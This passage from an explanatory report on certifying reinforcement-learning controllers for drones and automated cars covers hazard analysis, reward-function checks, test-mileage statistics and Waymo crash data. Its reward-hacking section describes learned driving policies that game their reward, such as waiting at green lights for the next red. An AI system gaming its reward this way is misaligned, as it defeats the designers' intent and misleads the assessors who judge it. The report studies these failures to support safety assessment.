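Their list of unsafe actions, however, puts weak avoidance under "stopped too soon, applied too long", whereas the *STPA Handbook* treats a command of the wrong strength as a form of giving the command. So the list has no entry for a drone that begins to avoid a tree correctly but turns back too early. It does include swerving when nothing is in the way, but every reported test had a tree in it, so the tests could not show how often this happens.

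### What "success" measured

In still air, the drone got round the tree in all 20 runs, but it broke the 0.25-metre rule on the way. A run counted as a success if the drone reached the other side, so the perfect score does not reflect this breach of the safety requirement. By the study's own definitions, the first hazard occurred even in still air, the easiest condition.

Senczyszyn and colleagues note that the breach did not lead to a loss. This is weak reassurance in a method that assumes worst-case surroundings, because a gust at the wrong moment could have closed the remaining distance. They defined a penalty for such breaches that falls from zero at 0.25 metres to −5 at the obstacle, so a drone that passes at 0.10 metres scores −3. They report success rates and flight paths, but not the penalty scores or the closest approach. An assessor should ask for the smallest distance to an obstacle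 in every run.

They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy where conditions closely match its training, with obstacles of uniform size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. The evidence does not support this, because the policy had already breached the separation rule without wind and failed in about one run in 20 at 4.5 m/s. If each delivery passes ten trees, with an independent 5% chance of failure at each, about 40% of deliveries would fail (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Trees in a forest also differ in size, so the proposed limits would rule out much of the mission.

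Even a well-supported wind limit has to be enforced by a person or a system, and the study lists no wind sensor on the simulated drone, only a laser rangefinder, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Success falls from 95% at 4.5 m/s to 55% at 9 m/s, but the study has no results between those speeds, and none for three trees in wind. An acceptance authority should set the operating domain from the mission before testing starts, so that the developer cannot choose limits afterwards to fit the conditions the policy handled.

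### Retraining, and two accounts of one test

The remedy was to add training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and to penalise the policy for coming too close to obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues omit the outcome from the 2026 paper for lack of space. However, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues report in their September 2025 slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, that training with wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

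The same slides state that the drone maintained the minimum separation in still air, but the paper reports a breach. The paper's account is more plausible because it gives the breach as a reason for changing the reward function, though only the recorded distances could show which account is correct.

The improvement to 95% is large, but it is again a success rate, and the slides do not give the separation after retraining. Retraining also produces a new policy, so the developer has to repeat the tests in still air and with three trees. Once the developer has trained the policy at the tested wind levels, testing at those levels is no longer a good way to find unknown hazards, so an assessor should choose some disturbances that the developer has not used in training.

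RL-STPA is part of a larger scheme, the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process, which the same team developed with Army funding. It has seven stages:

1. requirements;
2. the algorithm and the simulator;
3. reward and cost functions, with safety requirements;
4. training;
5. evaluation and validation of the trained policy;
6. comparison and qualification;
7. integration into the vehicle, and use.

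Developers repeat the process for every algorithm they are considering, and experience in use leads to new requirements. In the drone study, the disturbance tests belong to stage 5, and the team returned to stages 3 and 4 after seeing the results. The slides set no pass mark for stage 6, so a comparison can identify the best of several policies even if none is safe enough.

### What the search can miss

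Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on people to choose the phases. In the drone study, they took the phases from successful missions, so none covers a drone that has been blown off course or has tipped too far, although failure to recover from an excessive manoeuvre is one of the three hazards. Failures can also arise between phases, for instance if the drone leaves open airspace too fast and meets the first tree at an angle that never occurs when each phase is tested alone.

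The tests are also not guaranteed to find every loss scenario. Ordinary STPA has a similar problem. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe action provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the situations in which an action would be unsafe. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. For a learned controller, reviewers can at least check the list of tests against the list of hazards, a check the drone study would fail.

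Every loss scenario in the study came from a simulator, and the method assumes that the simulator is accurate. The strongest simulated wind, 18 m/s, was faster than the drone's speed limit, yet 40% of the runs in that wind succeeded. An assessor should ask which way the wind blew and how the simulator applied it to the drone. If real gusts among trees are more abrupt than the simulated wind, the policy may start to fail well below 4.5 m/s.

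## What the reward function and training record reveal

Disturbance tests like those in the drone study show how a finished policy fails. An assessor can also use the reward function and training record, which show what the developer trained the policy to do, to identify failures that nobody has tested for.

A reward function scores safety and progress on one scale, so an assessor can calculate how much progress offsets a given safety failure. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a simulated car gains 25 points for finishing its route and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. On these figures alone, a trip with a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of hitting another vehicle is worth 0.3 × 25 − 0.7 × 10 = 0.5 points, slightly more than staying put. Hitting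 a cyclist also carries the same penalty as swerving onto an empty verge. The full reward has further terms for speed and progress, and methods of this kind, known as safe RL, often limit risk through a separate cost function, so an assessor would need both formulas.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the training environment, such as a simulator bug that lets a policy skip the hard part of a task.

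For *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, an earlier RL driving system, in the widely used driving simulator CARLA. Roach's reward function rewards the car at every step for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward with no risk of a collision. Traffic lights in CARLA are red most of the time, so some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

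Many of the policies lost this habit with more training, but a milder form survived. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s once past it, presumably because slowing raised its chances of meeting a red light. An assessor who saw only the slowing could easily mistake it for caution.

A reward can also be too negative. *DriveMind* (2025) describes policies that learned to drive at close to zero speed when their reward consisted only of a collision penalty. Other hacks would not show up in the score. Imrie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which may endanger its load.

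### Eight checks, and a tolerable crash rate

The most thorough review of driving rewards is *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021). They examined 19 papers on RL for driving, studied 10 closely, and asked those 10 papers' authors for missing details. They also devised eight checks for reward functions. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning.

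| Check | What to look for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward pays for | One clear case, in a racing game |
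| Missing attributes | An outcome that the formula leaves out, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome counted twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the policy looked good | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

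Designers use reward shaping because it speeds up learning, but it can discourage good driving. One of the rewards penalised every lane change, even those that would give a pedestrian more room. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists points for heading and smooth steering among the commonly used reward terms.

Knox and colleagues' preference check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. One reward, from a system called CIRL, gave 1 point per km/h every tenth of a second and deducted 100 for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h, two steps of driving outweigh the collision penalty. Driving half of a 1 km route takes 300 steps, or 30 seconds, and earns 18,000 points. Subtracting 100 for the crash and 1,000 for a second in the oncoming lane leaves 16,900, while the parked car earns nothing. Seven of the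 nine rewards gave the crash a higher total than the parked car, including one from the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards.

The other two rewards needed a finer test. If p is the share of trips that succeed, and all the others end in a crash halfway, then driving and staying parked are worth the same when

parked total = p × success total + (1 − p) × crash total.

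For a controller that crosses road junctions, the reward totals were −1 for staying put, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash. Driving and staying put therefore score equally when the chance of success is p = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher if the car covers more than about 0.11 km per collision. The strictest reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, sets this threshold at 1.02 km. By the reviewers' rough estimate, a car that crashed once every 1.02 km would be crashing about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The published working for LeTS-Drive gives a crash total of −515.71, but the formula yields about −2,342, and the published 1.02 km follows from the second figure.

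The trained policies may drive far better than the reward requires, so these distances don't measure their crash rates. The calculation also relies on assumed route lengths and leaves out discounting. But an assessor can do it in an afternoon and use it to detect a collision penalty that is much too small.

Developers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small early in training, when the policy crashes constantly and may learn never to move if each crash brings a large penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. An assessor should therefore ask for both the starting and final penalties.

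### Newer rewards

Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's complicated reward with a simpler one. It gives up to 100 points for completing the route, reduces the points earned while the car breaks softer rules such as the speed limit, and ends the run with a 1-point penalty if the car collides. Because the total is finite, the car no longer gains by waiting at green lights. But a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0, so this reward also fails the preference check. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the points for the rest of the route, so a car loses about 100 points by crashing near the start but only about 2 by crashing in the last hundredth of the route.

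Even so, with much more training, the policy had a vehicle collision rate of 0.36 on the team's benchmark, compared with 2.42 for Roach. Failing the check is therefore a reason to examine how a policy behaves near the end of a route, but not proof that the policy is bad.

Others have tried to make reward design more systematic. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives the reward's terms from stated objectives, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how closely a reward matches a person's ranking of outcomes, though the measure can mislead if the stated ranking isn't the person's real one. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money. An authority could then compare the collision penalty with official figures, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned to a statistical life in 2020.

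Language models have begun to design rewards by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems that write a reward, train a policy, examine the result and revise the reward. On simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the two human raters judged all 9 unnatural. A care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A vehicle developer could use the same procedure, so an assessor should ask who or what wrote the reward.

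### A reward with a missing number

Imrie and colleagues publish a reward function for a small delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and stay out of unsafe zones. It deducts 0.1 points for each time step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so 100 unsafe steps carry the same penalty as one collision. The safety requirement allows 20 unsafe steps, which deduct 2 points in total. The reward function does not include this limit, because each step beyond the twentieth carries the same penalty as the steps before it.

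The vehicle also earns β points for each unit of distance it moves closer to the goal. Over a whole trip the intermediate distances cancel out, leaving β × D, where D is the starting distance. Imrie and colleagues give no value for β, so nobody can calculate from the paper how much progress would offset the penalty for a collision.

An assessor can still work out what the value would have to be. A crash halfway scores βD/2 − 10 and a parked vehicle scores 0, so the parked vehicle comes out ahead only if βD is less than 20. The safety requirement is stricter, since it allows a collision on at most 10% of missions. Setting p to 0.9 in the equation above, and ignoring discounting and unsafe zones, gives

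0 = 0.9βD + 0.1(βD/2 − 10), so βD ≈ 1.05.

If βD is any larger, driving can outscore staying parked even when more than one mission in ten ends in a collision.

The formula raises two more queries. It has no term for energy, although the vehicle must arrive before its supply runs out. It also subtracts costs that already have a minus sign, so on a literal reading a collision earns 10 points. This is probably a printing error, since the trained vehicle avoided the obstacle on most missions, but only the code can settle the matter. An assessor should therefore request:

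- the reward code that produced the released weights, with every constant and unit;
- the length of a time step, the discount factor and the conditions that end a run;
- the range of starting distances or route lengths;
- the average points from each term at the end of training;
- any reward settings that someone can change after training.

The last item matters for designs like the one in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which varies the reward weights during training and feeds them to the policy as inputs. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 2C points, where C ranges from 0 to 1, and the reward for reaching a waypoint is 0.25. With C at 1, the collision penalty equals the reward for eight waypoints, but with C at 0.1 it is less than the reward for one. Whoever sets C in the finished vehicle influences how much risk it takes, so the approval has to cover that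 setting. Similarly, *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses different rewards for fast driving, comfortable driving and stopping, and an assessor would have to check each of them.

### What belongs in a training record

Imrie and colleagues want the development log to include the network design, the software libraries and the reward function. For each training run, they track collisions and time in unsafe zones as well as the total reward, because the total can rise while safety gets worse. An assessor should look for at least the following:

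| Item | What an assessor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Range of training conditions | Which roads, speeds, weather and traffic in the operating domain are new to the policy |
| Results for every random seed | Whether the training method works reliably or the developer was lucky |
| Rejected candidates | How many policies the developer tried, and how the others failed |
| Changes of reward | Which bad behaviours appeared, and what the developer did about them |
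| Stopping rule | Whether the developer decided in advance when to stop, or picked a flattering moment |
| Version history | Which code, simulator and settings produced the weights in the vehicle |

The history of a reward function can explain terms that look arbitrary. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large reward for speed taught simulated motorway cars to accelerate until they crashed. The researchers lowered it, and the cars later began to change lanes endlessly. The researchers then added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane. This term was meant to suppress a fault, but an assessor who saw only the final formula might mistake it for a traffic rule. Knowing its purpose gives the assessor a reason to test what happens when the right lane is closed.

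The waiting at green lights shows why the stopping rule matters. It appeared after roughly 2 million training steps and disappeared later in many runs, so a developer who stopped training early could have released a policy that still waited. The software version also matters. When Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt Think2Drive, another RL driving system, they tried two versions of the underlying training code, and only one worked properly.

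A good test result is weaker evidence of safety when the developer chose the policy from many candidates by its test score. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, each with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each one 20 times. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)²⁰, or about 93%. If the developer reports only that policy, it will appear never to fail. Testing the chosen policy again on new runs would correct this, but an assessor who doesn't know about the other 19 has no reason to insist on it.

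### The same recipe, different policies

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In RL it typically affects the network's starting weights and the actions the policy tries. *GzDRL* (2026) isolates its effect with a simulated drone that learns to hover. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical policies, but the final scores from five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 7% of their average.

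Driving policies trained by the same method can vary widely between training runs. Jaeger and colleagues scored policies from 0 to 100, based on how much of the route the car completed and how many infractions it committed. Policies trained with the Roach method averaged 22 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 14. Their final method averaged 64 with a standard deviation of 2, though over only three seeds. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the total reward in paired reruns of a simulated driving task differed by up to 47%. In four of the five pairs, the safety cost differed more than twofold at some point in training.

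This variation makes it hard to tell whether changing the reward has helped. *Why2Speak* (2026), which does not concern vehicles, compares two reward functions over three seeds each and finds larger differences between runs than between rewards. If a developer changes the reward, retrains once and sees fewer crashes, the improvement may be due to the seed.

An assessor judging a frozen policy must test that policy, because average performance across training seeds does not describe it. The spread in performance across seeds matters when the developer retrains for an update. If the spread is wide, the new version may be much worse than the old one even though the developer followed the same training procedure.

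### Disclosure or behaviour alone

A good reward function doesn't guarantee a good policy. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on Roach's reward with two batch sizes (the number of samples used for each update of the weights). The average score was 34 with 256 samples but 2 with 1,024, because the policies trained with the larger batch had not learned to steer. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added risk terms to the reward, and the simulated car still crashed in 35.5% of its runs, down from 42.5%.

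These results support developers who want authorities to judge behaviour alone. Only the vehicle's actions can hurt anyone, and the reward function is not installed in the vehicle. A developer also has reason to treat the reward function as a trade secret, because it may have taken years to tune and a competitor could copy it in minutes. Compulsory disclosure might encourage developers to write a presentable formula and do the real tuning elsewhere, for example in the choice of training situations.

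Disclosing the reward formula helps assessors because it applies to every situation, while a test programme covers a limited number and the most dangerous ones are rare. If an assessor finds that the formula gives more reward for two-tenths of a second of driving than it deducts for a collision, they can use that finding to choose further tests.

Secrecy also makes disputes hard to settle. Think2Drive's developers reported a driving score of 56.8 but did not release the code or the model. Jaeger and colleagues calculated that the system's reported success rate in individual situations implied a score of about 0.6 if the test used the standard long routes. Their own reconstruction scored 7 on a different set of routes. They had to guess several missing settings, which may partly explain the low score, but nobody outside the original team can check whether it does.

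The case for disclosing the reward function to the assessor is stronger than the case for publishing it, because a confidentiality agreement can protect the developer's investment. If the developer still refuses, the assessor can describe three drives (parked, crashed halfway and successful) and ask for the total reward of each, calculated from the archived code while the assessor watches. Those three numbers are enough for the crash-rate calculation and reveal little of the formula. A developer who also refuses this should get no credit for how the policy was trained, and would have to prove the policy's safety from its behaviour alone, which takes an enormous amount of testing when the failures that matter are rare.

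## How much testing supports how low a failure rate

An assessor who has only test results can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. Suppose testers run n missions and none of them fails. If each mission fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean missions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

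(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Engineers call this approximation the rule of three.

In the drone study, the policy got past a single tree in still air in all 20 runs. The formula gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate, so this result supports only a success rate above about 86%. If the true failure rate were higher than 13.9%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the drone's failure rate is below 13.9%. To calculate that probability, the assessor would need some belief about the rate before testing.

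To support a failure rate of p, testers need about 3/p missions without a failure. The flight controller in the risk-matrix example failed 3 times in 10,000 missions, and supporting that rate would take about 10,000 failure-free missions. To earn a Remote rating over its life, the controller needed a rate of about one in a million, which would take 3 million failure-free missions to support.

### When some tests fail

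If k of the n tests fail, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. The equation has no simple solution, but a spreadsheet can solve it with the inverse beta function, using 0.95, k + 1 and n − k as inputs.

With 19 successes in 20 runs, the lower bound on the success rate drops to about 78%. The drone succeeded in 95% of its runs in a 4.5 m/s wind. If that figure came from 20 runs, the result used to support the proposed wind limit is compatible with a failure rate of more than one in five flights. For flights among three trees, 18 successes in 20 runs give a lower bound of only about 72%.

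Each failure also makes a given target more expensive to reach. These are the missions needed to support a rate of 3 in 10,000, and the chance that a controller three times better than that would pass:

| Failures allowed | Missions needed | Chance that a controller failing 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 2 | 21,000 | 65% |
| 5 | 35,000 | 86% |

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it would usually reject this good controller. A developer who wants to reduce that risk has to run a longer test that allows some failures, and has to choose its length before seeing any results.

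### What the formula assumes

The tests have to be independent. If failures depend mainly on the day's weather, 10,000 missions flown on 50 days are closer to 50 tests. Fifty days without a failure support only the claim that fewer than about 6% of days are dangerous. In a simulator with no randomness, a frozen policy that starts from the same position repeats the same flight, so 20 runs count as one test.

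Vehicles in a fleet aren't fully independent either. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a power cut that disables traffic signals and affects hundreds of automated cars at once. A faulty software update could also affect hundreds of cars at once. A fleet can drive millions of miles before the first such event, and those miles are little help in predicting how many cars will crash when it happens.

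The tests must also sample the conditions of real use in their real proportions. Suppose a policy fails on half of all gusty missions and on no others. If 1 in 1,000 test missions is gusty, the policy fails on 0.05% of tests. If 1 in 50 missions in service is gusty, it fails on 1% of them, 20 times the rate in testing. Deliberately difficult tests are better for finding faults, but their failure rate is not the failure rate in service.

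The policy must stay the same from the first test to the last. Suppose a developer retrains the policy and restarts the count after every failure, but the failure rate stays at 3 in 10,000 missions. Each test campaign then has about a 5% chance of reaching 10,000 missions without a failure, so over 14 campaigns the developer has a better than even chance of at least one success. An assessor therefore needs to know how many test campaigns the developer abandoned.

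Finally, the bound covers only the event the testers counted. The drone's 86% is a bound on how often it reaches the far side of the tree, not on how often it keeps the required distance from the tree.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known application to cars is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report that calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The largest test fleet it discusses, Google's, had driven about 1.3 million miles. The report takes its formula from reliability textbooks. Ladkin (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, that some of the list's members had dealt with such calculations for decades.

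Kalra and Paddock used US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles:

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
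| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion. The last row comes from the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²,

where λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ the fleet's true rate. The value 1.645 sets the 95% confidence, and 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing if it really is 20% safer. Without the 0.842 the requirement falls to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that deserved to pass would fail half the time. The difference between the two rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. For a 5% improvement the figure is 215 billion miles.

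The number of miles needed also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, and at that level about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, is more optimistic. He calculates that the test mileage required for fatal crashes is "only in the millions" of miles in the United States and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where human drivers have very few fatal crashes. The rule of three gives little support to a figure at the low end of "millions". A fleet with no deaths in 10 million miles could still have a rate of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the US average. Anyone who gives an authority such a figure should have to state the human crash rate and the confidence level used to calculate it.

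### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the crash reports that US regulators require with police data for human drivers in the same places. In this comparison, which counts crashes regardless of fault, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

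The second figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo's numbers imply about 3 serious crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. With a count of 3, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8. If the 58 is exact, the true reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, which is still large.

The figure of 58 is approximate. To estimate the human injury rate, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, and it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

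*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides a rough independent check based on about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers leave many small bumps unreported, so the researchers read the account of each Waymo incident and counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

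The two studies use very different human baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues assume 1.27. The baselines cover different years, and Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes in the city than the first baseline and 76% fewer than the second, so the crash rate was lower on both, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

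Smaller groups of crashes support much weaker conclusions. Teoh and colleagues found 3 Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's own data, which cover more miles, include 9 injury crashes with cyclists, 86% fewer than expected for human drivers. An authority that requires separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists may have to wait years longer for them than for the total.

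Critics have raised several other points about these comparisons:

- The comparisons are with the average driver, not with a careful one.
- About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure.
- The comparisons leave out motorways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.
- The mileage comes from Waymo itself. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 comparable driverless crashes, but Teoh and colleagues had no mileage from which to calculate a rate.

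*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The mix can show that an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes happen at junctions, but not how often the fleet crashes.

Koopman and Widen describe another distortion, which they call a risk subsidy. A new car may owe its good record to automatic emergency braking even though its automated driver makes it more dangerous, and a comparison with older cars would hide this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the latest generation of those cars, so modern equipment explains little of the difference.

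Automated fleets have still not driven enough miles to show that their rate of fatal crashes is low. A fleet that matched the human rate in the Teoh study would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's total has since come close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical test of fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

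None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RL. Waymo's safety page doesn't mention RL, and the crash reports don't describe how the developer trained the software. The results are evidence about complete vehicles, including their maps, sensors and remote assistance. They show that an automated fleet can achieve a low crash rate, but the developer of another learned controller cannot use that rate as evidence of its own controller's safety.

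### Counting what was known before the tests

The rule of three does not use what an assessor knew before testing. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a prior, which states how probable each possible failure rate was before the tests. Few assessors could justify a complete prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have applied to autonomous vehicles, asks for less. The assessor might state only that the failure rate is, with probability θ, no higher than some low value ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the weakest conclusion. For tests without failure, that prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n clean missions, the probability that the rate is no higher than p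 is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Let p be 3 in 10,000 and ε be 1 in 100,000. The number of clean missions needed to reach 95% then depends heavily on θ:

| Belief before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean missions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10,150 |
| 80% | 5,400 |
| 90% | 2,600 |
| 95% | None |

The main objection to this method is that the prior can determine the whole conclusion. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence saves no testing, and one who starts at 95% needs none. Testing alone would take about 230,000 missions without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 at 90% confidence. A developer who asks to use the third row is therefore asking for credit equivalent to far more than the 7,400 missions it saves.

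The belief can rest on evidence other than tests, such as a mechanical stop that prevents dangerous steering angles or a proof about part of the controller, which the rule of three does not take into account. The assessor must also write the belief down, so others can challenge it. But for a new learned controller, there is rarely a record linking the quality of the training process to later failure rates, so a θ of 90% based on careful development would be little more than an opinion. An authority could reasonably accept a high θ when it rests on a physical limit or a checked proof, and otherwise require the full 10,000 missions.

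A failed test can greatly reduce the probability that the method guarantees. After a failure, the worst prior is one under which a good controller would almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the controller is not a good one. In the 80% case, if the assessor also assumes that no controller can fail less often than once in 10 million missions, one failure in the 5,400 missions would cut the guaranteed probability from 95% to below 1%.

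### Test results after retraining

Strictly speaking, tests done before retraining bound the failure rate of a policy that is no longer in the vehicle. Pooling the results of several versions bounds only their average failure rate. Suppose ten versions fly 1,000 missions each, and the last one fails on average once in 500 missions. That version still has a 14% chance of completing its 1,000 missions without a failure. If it does, and the other nine also have no failures, the pooled bound is 3 in 10,000, nearly seven times lower than the last version's true rate.

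Waymo also pools its mileage across software releases, because dividing it by release would weaken the statistics, and it assesses each new release separately before use. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole. Quartz gives Waymo's total to March 2026 as just over 220 million miles, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. Even if one release had driven all of those miles without a death, the bound for that release would be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the US average in 2013. A fleet that updates its software often may never drive far enough on one version to support a claim about deaths.

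An assessor can reuse old test results by combining them with a belief that the new policy is no worse than the old one. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure, after 30,000 clean missions, that the old policy fails at most once in 10,000 missions, and 90% sure, after reviewing the changes, that the new policy is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are right, and so that the new policy also fails at most once in 10,000 missions, is at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 85%. With 85% in the formula above, about 6,000 clean missions with the new policy, instead of 10,000, would support a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. This argument depends heavily on the 90%, which is hard to justify in RL because policies from the same training procedure can differ widely between random seeds.

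In a stricter method, the developer feeds the new policy the observations recorded on the old policy's missions and compares the two policies' actions. If the new policy chooses exactly the same action at every step of a mission, that mission would have gone the same way, so the old result counts for the new policy. If the policies differ on a share d of missions, the new failure rate can be at most the old rate plus d, even if the new policy fails every time it differs. With 30,000 recorded missions and no differences, d is below about 1 in 10,000.

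This could work for a policy that chooses among a few settings, such as the three following gaps of the cruise controller on Interstate 24. A retrained steering policy will usually produce slightly different angles at almost every step, so d will be close to 1 and the bound will be useless. The assessor then has to run new missions, on the road or in a simulator, to find out whether the small differences matter.

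## What simulation can show about rare failures

Simulated missions are inexpensive, so developers can run enough of them to study failures that are too rare for road tests. The results are reliable only if the simulated traffic contains dangerous situations in realistic proportions and the simulated vehicle responds as the real one would.

### From encounters to injuries

Scenario-based risk estimation divides driving into types of situation, called scenarios, such as another car cutting in. The estimate is a sum over all the scenarios:

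injuries per hour = Σ (encounters per hour) × (chance of a collision in an encounter) × (chance of injury in a collision).

De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) tried this on an adaptive cruise control in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*. They counted encounters with each scenario in 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers on a 50 km route, then simulated thousands of variations of each one. They used the impact speed to estimate the chance of at least a moderate injury. The cruise control was hand-written, but the method would work the same way for a learned one.

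| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Injuries per million encounters | Injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 3.7 | 17.5 |
| The car catches up with a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |

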